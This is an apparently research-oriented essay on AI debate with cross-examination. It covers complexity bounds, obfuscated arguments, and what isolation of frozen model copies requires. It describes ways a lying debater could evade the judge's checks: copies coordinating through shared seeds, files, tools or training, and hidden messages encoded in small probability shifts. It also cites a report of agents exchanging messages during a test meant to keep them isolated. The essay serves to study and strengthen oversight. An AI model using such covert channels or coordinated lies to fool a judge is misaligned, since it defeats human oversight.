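The organisers tell judges to assume that at least one debater never lies or misleads. A debater proven to have lied therefore loses, and any claim that both debaters accept counts as true. Barnes and colleagues admit that nothing guarantees this assumption, but they argue that it doesn't harm the incentives. If honesty beats every dishonest strategy under this rule, then honesty is the best strategy, and it doesn't matter how the judge decides between two liars.

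Early in training, however, both models may be partly dishonest. A judge who rewards only complete honesty gives them no reason to become slightly more honest. One reader of the writeup replied that if many debates end when somebody catches a lie, the debater who lies more often will usually be caught first, which would favour the more honest one.

Human debaters can't be copied, so Barnes and colleagues proposed two substitutes for cross-examining a frozen copy. In the first, if a reply surprises the opponent, the debate returns to the original statement, the debater commits to one meaning, and the debate continues from there. In the second, each debater has a partner who has seen the debate only up to that statement and answers the same question. The accuser's partner then guesses which of the two answers came from the person who had seen less, and the accuser wins if the guess is right.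 Barnes and colleagues had not tested the second method. A reader pointed out that a blind guess succeeds half the time, so any debater who expects to lose should make an accusation immediately.

### The argument for NEXP as published

The published argument is about a computation of 2^n steps whose memory is too large for the judge to read. The dishonest debater claims a false final state and describes the states at the beginning, the middle and the end. If the states were short, the honest debater could bisect the run, as in refereed delegation. But since the judge can't read a whole state, each description fits many different states. After a few halvings, there may be exponentially many versions of the middle state that fit the beginning and exponentially many others that fit the end, but none that fits both. The honest debater then can't tell which half to attack. Hashes would commit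 the dishonest debater to specific states, but only if that debater can't find collisions.

With cross-examination, the honest debater can ask copies of its opponent, frozen at the start of the debate, for any single bit of any state. Because the copies are frozen before either half comes into dispute, their answers can't depend on which half is disputed. The argument assumes that for each bit, the copies give one answer more than half the time. The majority answers then form a record of the whole run, and the honest debater plays as if the opponent had written it down. At each halving, the honest debater chooses a half that contains an error in this record.

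The debate eventually reaches a single step, which involves only a few bits. If the dishonest debater reports these bits as they appear in the record, the judge can see that the step is wrong. If it changes one, the honest debater asks copies from the start for that bit until one contradicts the change.

This argument leaves two gaps. The smaller is that it treats the majority assumption as its first case and gives no second one. A bit has only two values, so the copies lack a majority answer only if they split exactly evenly or sometimes refuse to give a value. The larger gap is that the computation in the argument is deterministic, so the argument reaches only EXP, which a referee with private questions can already decide. A problem in NEXP needs a nondeterministic machine, which accepts if some series of free choices leads to acceptance, so a debater who says yes must also commit to those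 choices.

### A table and a challenger

A simpler game closes both gaps without halving. One debater, the claimant, says a nondeterministic machine has an accepting run on the input. The other, the challenger, denies it. If the run has 2^50 steps, its computation table has about 2^100 bits, each with an address of about 100 bits. We can divide the machine's steps into small logical operations so that each rule of the table involves at most four bits. Other rules require the first row to contain the input and the last row to accept. The claim is true exactly if the table can be filled in so that every rule is satisfied.

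1. At the start, the judge saves a copy of the claimant.
2. The challenger names one rule that it says the claimant's table breaks.
3. The judge asks four fresh copies of the claimant for one bit each. A copy sees only the address of its own bit.
4. The challenger wins if the answers break the rule, or if any copy replies with something other than 0 or 1.
5. Otherwise, the judge repeats steps 3 and 4 with new copies. The claimant wins if it passes 75 trials.

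If the claim is true, an honest claimant chooses a valid table in advance, its copies all answer from it, and it always wins.

If the claim is false, every fixed table of answers breaks some rule. Copies that always give the same answer for the same address form such a table, so the challenger names the broken rule and wins in the first trial. A lying claimant could instead let its copies answer at random. The challenger then considers the table that lists, for each bit, the answer a copy is more likely to give, or 0 if the two are equally likely. This table also breaks some rule, and the challenger names it. Each of the four copies gives the answer in the table, or refuses to answer, with probability at least 1/2. The copies choose independently, so all four do this with probability at least 1/16, and the claimant then loses. The chance of surviving 75 trials is at most (15/16)^75, or about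 0.8%.

The judge asks at most 300 one-bit questions. Both missing cases are covered, because an even split still leaves a chance of 1/16 and a refusal loses.

The copies must not know which rule the judge is checking. For example, no values of three bits x, y and z satisfy all three of the rules that x equals y, that y equals z, and that x differs from z. Copies who knew the rule could still pass every check by answering 0 for both bits under the first two rules, and 0 for x and 1 for z under the third. Copies who know only the name of their bit have to give z the same value under the second rule as under the third.

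A real model may be honest and still make occasional mistakes. If each answer is wrong with probability 1%, an honest claimant gives 300 correct answers in a row only about 5% of the time. The judge can reduce this risk by asking five copies for each bit and taking the majority answer. The majority is wrong with probability about one in 100,000, so the honest claimant loses with probability at most 0.3% over 300 answers. This doesn't help a liar, because the majority of five copies still gives the more likely answer at least half the time.

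### What the challenger has to know

The challenger can name a broken rule only if it knows how the claimant's copies will answer. Suppose a lying claimant draws a secret random number before the debate and every copy remembers it. The number selects one table from a huge set, each of which breaks a single rule in a different place. The copies never contradict each other, and a challenger that doesn't know the number can only guess where the error is, so the simple game fails.

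Barnes and colleagues rule this out by assuming that each debater, as a copy of the other, knows everything the other knows, including how the other's copies would answer. A reader objected that two copies of one model could work on opposite sides of a question and so learn different things. Someone suggested in reply that the debaters could share activations as well as weights, which would let the challenger read the secret number.

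Even when no number is secret, the outcome depends on who adapts to whom. A challenger who knows the claimant's table wins almost every time. But if the claimant knows which rules the challenger tends to name, it can put its error elsewhere. When neither can rely on the other's strategy staying fixed, the game may have no equilibrium, like rock-paper-scissors between teams without shared randomness. Barnes and colleagues raise the same worry about training, where the challenger might learn to find an error just as the claimant learns to move it.

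A judge that is a computer program can avoid the problem by using the multi-prover proof of Babai and colleagues. Its algebraic tests need no challenger and remain sound when the provers share random bits. The copies can play both provers, as long as the copy playing the second prover receives only its own question. The claim that debate with cross-examination can decide every problem in NEXP is therefore correct for such a judge, whatever the challenger knows.

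### Why one-sided questioning stops at NEXP

If the judge can question copies of only the claimant, and the challenger knows the claimant's strategy, the game can decide only problems in NEXP. A nondeterministic machine guesses this strategy, which gives a probability for each answer in each of the at most exponentially many situations that the claimant or one of its copies could face. Rounding the probabilities has little effect. In a debate with 1,000 one-bit answers, rounding each probability to 20 binary places changes the claimant's chance of winning by less than 0.1 percentage points.

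The rest of the proof is the same as for refereed games in which only the yes-prover forgets, so the game decides exactly the problems in NEXP.

Barnes and colleagues' rules let both debaters question each other's copies, so the judge can also decide every problem in coNEXP by examining copies of the debater who says no. If both sides must answer from fixed tables, the referee can compare their solutions and decide every problem in EXP^NP, as in games where neither prover remembers earlier questions. NEXP is therefore a lower bound on what the published protocol can decide, and the protocol can decide more unless NEXP equals coNEXP.

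### A rival in place of algebra

Two isolated provers are as powerful as a fixed table of answers, and freezing a copy of the claimant turns its answers into such a table. The multi-prover proof and the debate differ in how the judge finds an error in the table. The algebraic test by Babai and colleagues needs about 8 × 10^18 questions for labels of 100 bits, while a judge with an honest challenger needs 300.

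But the multi-prover proof rejects false claims even if every prover lies. In the challenger's game, the verifier accepts a false claim if the challenger is dishonest or can't find the error. An honest challenger has to search a table of 2^100 bits for that error, and an honest claimant in a NEXP problem has to find a valid table.

The challenger's game has another advantage, because it still works when the computation consults a person. A multi-prover proof needs a formula for each step, and human judgement has none. In the challenger's game, the judge can read a disputed question from the table and put it to a person. If the question is 1,000 bits long, the rule linking it to its answer involves 1,001 bits, and copies that answer at random might almost never all give their more likely answers. The challenger therefore needs a choice between two accusations:

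- The copies are inconsistent about a particular bit. If the less likely answer has a probability above 1/2,002, the judge sees a contradiction with probability over 99% after asking 9,300 copies for that bit.
- A particular rule is broken. If no bit is that inconsistent, all 1,001 copies give their more likely answers at least half the time, and seven trials leave the liar a chance below 1%.

A person then has to answer at most seven questions, however long the computation is. But the honest claimant's copies must answer thousands of times without an error, unless the judge again uses the majority of several answers in place of each single answer.

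### How others have used the claim

In July 2020, Evan Hubinger compared several alignment proposals in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*. He wrote that debate with cross-examination reaches NEXP and gave Barnes and colleagues' argument as the proof. He says a proposal accesses a class if a person limited to polynomial time can train the model so that every optimal model answers all problems in the class correctly. He gives only lower bounds on what each proposal can access. One commenter objected that nobody can build a machine that plays optimally if that requires solving problems outside P, so a proof about optimal play doesn't show that real systems are safe. Hubinger agreed that such proofs don't automatically carry over to real models, and replied that a proposal then needs other guarantees that hold for models that aren't optimal.

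Hubinger also describes, in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), a debate in which each model can question an earlier copy of its opponent and examine its internal workings with interpretability tools. A debater could then win by showing the judge that the other's reasoning was dishonest. Such tools might also help a challenger predict the copies' answers.

Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, repeats in passing that cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP. He objects that the methods of interactive proofs apply to mathematically precise problems, and that the theorem equating the power of single-prover proofs with PSPACE fails when the computation queries human judgement as a black box. This objection doesn't apply to the challenger's game, which uses no algebra, but the game needs people's judgements to be correct and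 unbiased, a requirement Nayebi also criticises.

In 2026, "cross-examination" appears with two other meanings. One is in *Debate is efficient with your time*, by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, where one prover writes out a whole computation and the other points to one wrong step. The paper cites the OpenAI writeup, but its game has no frozen copies. Both debaters see every message, the judge reads only a few bits of the transcript, and the class is PSPACE/poly instead of NEXP.

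*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) uses the term for the 2023 protocol for computations with random steps. One debater states the probability of each step, and the other may stop the debate and dispute it. The two random numbers that decide the step come from isolated copies of the debaters, so neither side can choose its number after seeing the other's. No judge compares the copies' answers, so this use of isolation doesn't raise the protocol's power to NEXP.

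Their main result concerns a debater who wins honestly but also tells the judge something unrelated to the question. The judge has to tolerate small errors in the stated probabilities, so the debater can encode a message by shifting each one slightly without being caught. In their model, the amount of information sent this way grows in proportion to the number of rounds. They suggest checking for deviations that persist over several rounds, which reduces this freedom but gives the judge more work. In the table game, an honest claimant has a similar freedom if several valid tables exist, since it can choose among them.

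### Evasive answers

In a formal game, the judge can treat any reply other than 0 or 1 as a loss. This rule is harder to apply in ordinary language, because some questions have no good yes-or-no answer. For example, a debater who refuses to say whether the king of France is bald is not being evasive, because there is no king of France. Barnes and Christiano later changed the rules so that the judge decides which of two answers is better, not whether a claim is true. An honest copy can then reply that there is no such king.

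Barnes and colleagues argue that a lying debater can avoid commitment through vague replies only by giving up the claims it wants to use. For example, a copy may reply that a claim C is badly framed and neither true nor false. If the debater then uses C to support its case, the opponent can quote the reply. Barnes and colleagues call this reasoning hand-wavy and think some mix of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat the protocol.

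Questioners can abuse the rule too. A reader warned that a question could be so obscure that even an honest debater's copies would answer it differently. The judge would then have to decide whether the difference matters to the dispute. Answers to short yes-or-no questions are easier to compare, but such questions expose fewer tricks.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Both the PSPACE and the NEXP results assume debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano had hoped that capable models without it could still guide a judge through an exponentially large argument by expanding only a few parts of it. By December 2020, when they wrote *Debate update*, they were much less optimistic. They concluded that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, the judge can only trust conclusions in MA, meaning those with an argument short enough for a debater to write out in full.

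The obstacle is the obfuscated argument, in which both debaters know that some step is wrong but neither can find it. Cross-examination doesn't help, because the liar's copies can commit to every step without contradicting themselves, and the honest debater still doesn't know which step to attack.

A liar can build such an argument in formal logic. To defend a false claim F, it picks a statement A that both debaters consider 50% likely, and claims both A and "if A, then F". One of these is false, but nobody knows which. To defend A, it picks another uncertain statement B and claims both "if B, then A" and "if 'if B, then A' is true, then A". It defends "if A, then F" in the same way with a third statement C. Exactly one of the four new claims is false. For instance, if A is true, both claims defending A are true, and which of the other two is false depends on C.

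Each further level doubles the number of claims but leaves only one of them false. After 20 levels there are about a million claims, and an honest debater who has to guess at every branch has about a one-in-a-million chance of reaching the false one.

Barnes and Christiano also give the example of RSA-2048, a product of two large primes that nobody has publicly factored. The honest debater argues that a standard test shows the number is composite, and proves that the test works. The dishonest debater claims that the number has no prime factors below some number X and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but if the honest debater could reliably tell which, it could factor the number. The dishonest debater can reply that the honest proof must contain a mistake too, though it can't locate the mistake.

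Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to fool a judge, since the two arguments look very different. The physics puzzles worried them more. They could construct obfuscated arguments for all the puzzles they were studying, and the honest arguments were also long chains in which many steps had to be right. In one pair of honest arguments, each had about 30 steps when less than half of it was written out. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single step, which Barnes and Christiano think is probably unreasonable.

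One reader suggested that both debaters first write out their full arguments, so that each could quote from the other's. Barnes replied that this works only for arguments short enough to write down, which is the limit they had already found. Another reader proposed debating whether the opponent's argument is of the suspicious kind. Barnes agreed that this was the obvious next step. But an expert may recognise a bad approach only from experience of solving many similar problems, which is hard to turn into steps a judge can check.

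Prover-estimator debate, by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, doesn't require the opponent to find the flaw and uses no frozen copies, but its guarantee for an honest prover holds only if the argument is stable. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) calls obfuscated arguments the main way that debate could fail to reproduce the judgement it is meant to speed up. The sketch expects prover-estimator debate to avoid them, but asks developers to prove that whichever protocol they use gives nearly the same answers as the full process. For cross-examination, the known proofs show this only when the honest debater can search the whole table.

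## What the isolation of provers means for copies of one model

Cross-examination treats saved copies of a debater as isolated provers. Whether they are isolated depends on how the model is run. Fortnow and colleagues define a prover as a function that takes the input and the prover's own conversation so far and returns a message, so the input is the only thing two provers both read. A language model fits this definition well because its weights, its context and the random numbers used for sampling determine its output, apart from small hardware effects. Two copies are isolated if neither copy's weights, context or random numbers depend on what the referee has asked the other.

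### What the copies may share

Identical weights and a common prompt amount to a plan the provers agreed on beforehand, which the theory allows. The prompt may contain a complete false story with answers to thousands of likely questions. The copies may also know the referee's program, but not its random choices.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random, starting from a number called a seed. If each copy has its own seed, the draws are private coins. If the copies share a secret seed, they can coordinate their random choices, for example by all picking the same one of a thousand false stories. Shared random bits do not raise the provers' best chance of fooling the referee, so a shared seed is also harmless unless a challenger has to predict the copies' answers.

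Ordinary processors give the copies no entanglement, so the limits for provers with random bits apply. The CHSH test for entanglement can therefore test for leaks. If two copies win at least 8,000 of 10,000 rounds, information is almost certainly passing between them. A score near 75% would not prove that they are isolated, because copies with an open channel may not use it.

### What breaks the condition

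Several ordinary features of AI systems break isolation, and each undermines a particular step of the proofs:

- Shared memory or files. If one copy saves its answers where another can read them, the second copy can repeat them, and the consistency check never fails.
- A carried-over context. Suppose the referee is testing whether a table is linear along a line and has received the values 4 at point 2 and 10 at point 5. If it asks for the value at point 9 in the same conversation, the model can work out that 18 fits. A fresh copy that sees only the 9 can't do this. With a carried-over context, passing the test no longer shows that the table has low degree.
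- Tool access. A copy with a browser or a command line can post its question where another copy will find it. This defeats the consistency check in the same way as a shared file. The copy might also find the referee's random numbers, and a liar who knows the secret point can send a false polynomial that is correct there.
- A question that reveals what the other copy was asked. "The other copy included 5 in the range. Do you agree?" gives away the answer to repeat. "What is x in the clause 'x = 1 or y = 0'?" gives away the clause, so the answers need not come from a single assignment.
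- Weights updated between questions. If a developer trains the model on the first copy's conversation before starting the second, the second may have learned what to repeat. Even an unrelated update can do damage, because honest copies may then answer from two different tables and fail the consistency check. Updates between complete runs are harmless if the referee tosses new coins, since the theory lets provers talk between runs.

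METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents had exchanged messages during a test that was supposed to keep them isolated. Telling copies not to communicate is therefore not enough, so the software that runs them has to prevent communication. If a single system has to process all the questions, encrypting them can replace the separation, though with a weaker guarantee.

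Some questions reveal a good deal to a copy without breaking isolation. In Barnes and colleagues' iceberg example, the honest debater asks a copy whether the displacement includes the air. The copy can guess that this ambiguity matters, but it has to answer before it knows which claim the debater will attack. If the debater chose the attack first and worded the question to match, the copy could choose whichever meaning was safe.

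One reader found a leak in the protocol's version for two-person teams. When a debater accuses the opponent of changing an answer, the accuser's partner gets to read the whole debate so far. A debater caught between two conflicting answers could therefore make an accusation just to let the partner work out which one to give.

### Fixed answers and sampled answers

Temperature controls how random the sampling is. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most probable token. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains that, in theory, the output should then be the same every time. A copy run this way is close to an oracle. At higher temperatures, a copy may give a different answer each time.

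Sampling doesn't help copies that lie, because they could have made their random choices in advance. Copies also make the referee's job easier in one respect. In Fortnow and colleagues' protocol, where a group of provers must agree on each answer, the referee draws the group at random from a large pool because separate provers can specialise in different answers. The probability that a group of 30 agrees on an answer most of the pool would not give is then at most (2/3)^30, or about one in 190,000. Fresh copies with the same prompt and no labels can't specialise. If a question has two possible answers, the probability that 30 copies with separate seeds all give the less likely one is at most 2^−30, or about one in a billion.

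Honest sampled copies would often fail such a demand for unanimity, so the referee should compare majority answers, as in the challenger's game.

Setting the temperature to zero doesn't remove all variation in a model's output. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) explains that servers process several users' requests in one batch and split the arithmetic across many processor cores. This can change the order of additions and therefore the rounding, the same problem that can make an honest server lose a dispute in refereed delegation. The paper also cites Atil and colleagues, who found that a model's accuracy on the same test varied by double-digit percentages between runs at temperature zero.

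These differences matter most when the model gives similar probabilities to different answers. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) finds that token probabilities vary significantly across processors and batch sizes when they are between 0.2 and 0.8, but hardly vary when they are close to 0 or 1. *M-GATE* (2026), a language benchmark, notes that at temperature zero the remaining variation affects only the few items where two options are almost equally likely, while sampling can change any answer the model is less than certain of. Some reasoning models don't accept temperature zero. A contradiction between two copies is therefore weak evidence of lying if the model finds both answers about equally likely, and much stronger evidence if each copy gives its answer with a probability near 1.

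Many differences between runs don't matter to a referee. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) argues that a controlled process doesn't need identical outputs, only outputs that agree in the properties the process uses. A referee who asks for one bit can ignore how each copy explains it. When the copies answer in free text, somebody has to decide whether "dog" and "canine" count as the same answer, and that decision depends on what the debate is about.

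Because of batching, a copy's output can also depend slightly on how busy the server is, and so perhaps on whether another copy is running. It is hard to see how a liar could use rounding errors to send a message, but the referee can close this channel by running the copies at different times or on separate machines. The provider may also change its system between two questions. *Stochastic CHAOS* notes that OpenAI returns a fingerprint of the system to help users track such changes, so a referee could discard any run in which the fingerprint changes.

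### How alike separate runs are

In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) measured how often separate runs of a model give the same answer. In November 2025 they gave 16 models 12 open-ended requests, such as "name any city in the world". Each model answered each request 50 times in each of three versions, with no memory shared between runs. The model could choose freely in the first version, was asked to match another language model in the second, and was asked to differ from it in the third. The researchers also gave 301 people the same tasks, with a chance of a $1 bonus. The table shows how often two answers agreed on average.

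| Who answers | Free choice | Goal is to match | Goal is to differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two runs of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 37% | 53% | 9% |
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |

If two runs of a model agree on a question 58% of the time, the model's most common answer comes up between 58% and 76% of the time. So even when two runs usually agree, a sampled copy can still be far from a fixed table of answers. Agreement rates also varied widely between models. Runs of Google's Gemma3-27B agreed more than 90% of the time in all three versions of the task, including the one in which they should have differed. Runs of DeepSeek-8B agreed 27% of the time when choosing freely and 39% when trying to match. A referee would therefore have to measure the consistency of the particular model it questions.

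The runs matched more often when matching was the goal because the models looked for an obvious answer. When asked for a positive number, they picked 1 in 5.8% of free choices and 78.8% of choices where the goal was to match. Lowering the temperature as far as each model allowed made runs agree significantly more often in all three versions. Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy changed the average agreement by about two percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

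Copies can therefore coordinate fairly well without a plan, but not well enough to keep an improvised lie consistent over many checks. If two copies match 72% of the time when they invent a missing detail, they pass 20 such checks in a row with probability 0.72^20, or about 0.14%. Copies that share a prepared story match every time on the points it covers and have to improvise only on the rest.

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 models on 28 multiple-choice questions from earlier experiments with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Each model answered each question 90 times, 30 times in each of three random orders of the options. Models from the same family coordinated better than a mixed group, but on some questions the models missed a choice that was obvious to people. One question asked players to match each other's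 choice of what to win, and the options were champagne, chocolate, money, a trophy or nothing. Two people agreed 87% of the time, mostly on money. Two answers from the models agreed 54% of the time, and the models chose chocolate most often.

More reasoning did not help the models coordinate. GPT-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, often reasoned at length and then settled on an arbitrary rule such as taking the first option. This rule fails if two copies see the options in different orders. A referee can therefore shuffle the options separately for each copy, which makes it harder for copies to coordinate an improvised lie without hindering honest copies that know the answer.

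Under cross-examination, a debater does better if its answers match those of its own copies but are hard to predict for its opponent, which is also a copy of the same model. In Ballestero and colleagues' experiment, models were better than people at giving matching answers and worse at giving different ones. This should help the honest side in a debate, because the honest debater finds the same answers obvious as its opponent does and can therefore predict an improvised lie.

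These experiments measured agreement on questions that have no true answer, so they don't show whether questioning separate runs exposes a false answer. In *Compromising Honesty and Harmlessness in Language Models via Deception Attacks* (2025), models instructed to deceive varied widely in how often they kept lying when asked a follow-up question, and some of the later lies were inconsistent with the first. A direct test would ask the follow-up question of fresh copies that have the same instruction but haven't seen the first lie.

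### Whether sameness helps a liar

Copies of one model share their knowledge, habits and errors, so they can agree on a falsehood without trying to deceive, which is a serious problem for a judge who treats agreement as corroboration. Suppose a model answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and both answers are equally likely beforehand. If ten independent witnesses with this accuracy all answer yes, the odds that yes is correct are about a million to one. If the ten are copies that always give the same answer, the odds are four to one, the same as after asking a single copy. Using different models solves only part of the problem. Ballestero and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues, who found that the answers of different language models are highly correlated when they are wrong.

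Multi-prover proofs are sound even against identical provers with a perfectly rehearsed story, because the referee tests the answers for errors as well as for agreement. If identical copies of a model at temperature zero lie, their answers will be consistent, but the error will also stay in one place, where those tests can find it.

If the question depends on human judgement, however, the algebraic tests don't apply, and the referee relies on a challenger, which in AI debate is usually another copy of the same model. A challenger that shares the claimant's false belief won't dispute it. Using copies of one model can therefore weaken a debate, although it doesn't reduce the soundness of a multi-prover proof.

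A judge can also learn something from copies that have received different instructions. Suppose a debater is assigned to defend a machine that supposedly runs forever without fuel. A fresh copy without this assignment may say that such machines are impossible. The contradiction is evidence of what the model would say without an assigned side, but it isn't a failed consistency check, because the two copies never had a common plan. A copy frozen during the debate, as in cross-examination, doesn't provide the same evidence because it already knows its side.

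### Training copies together

The arguments so far concern copies whose weights stay fixed while the referee questions them. Training can create the common plan. Suppose a model gives the true answer to a question in 40% of its runs and one particular false answer in the other 60%, and a developer rewards two copies whenever their answers match. The false answer matches the other copy's answer 60% of the time, and the true answer matches it 40% of the time. Training therefore makes the false answer more common, until every copy gives it. To reverse this, the developer would have to add a reward for the true answer of more than 0.2 times the reward for a match, which requires some way to recognise the true answer.

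This can happen without any messages between the copies or any intent to deceive. Afterwards the copies pass every consistency check, even if they run on separate machines, so a judge who looks only for contradictions would mistake the trained story for the truth. If the referee also tests the table for errors, the proof still holds, because it already allows the provers to prepare a plan in advance, and training is just one way of doing that.

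Training can also make the referee's questions predictable. Suppose a developer rewards the copies for their answers to a stored list of 10,000 questions, out of the 2^100 that the referee could ask. The copies can learn to pass the referee's checks on those questions and lie on all others. The proof assumes the referee draws its questions at random after the provers have fixed their plan, so the referee has to draw new questions once training has ended. If training continues, the referee has to draw new questions for every run.
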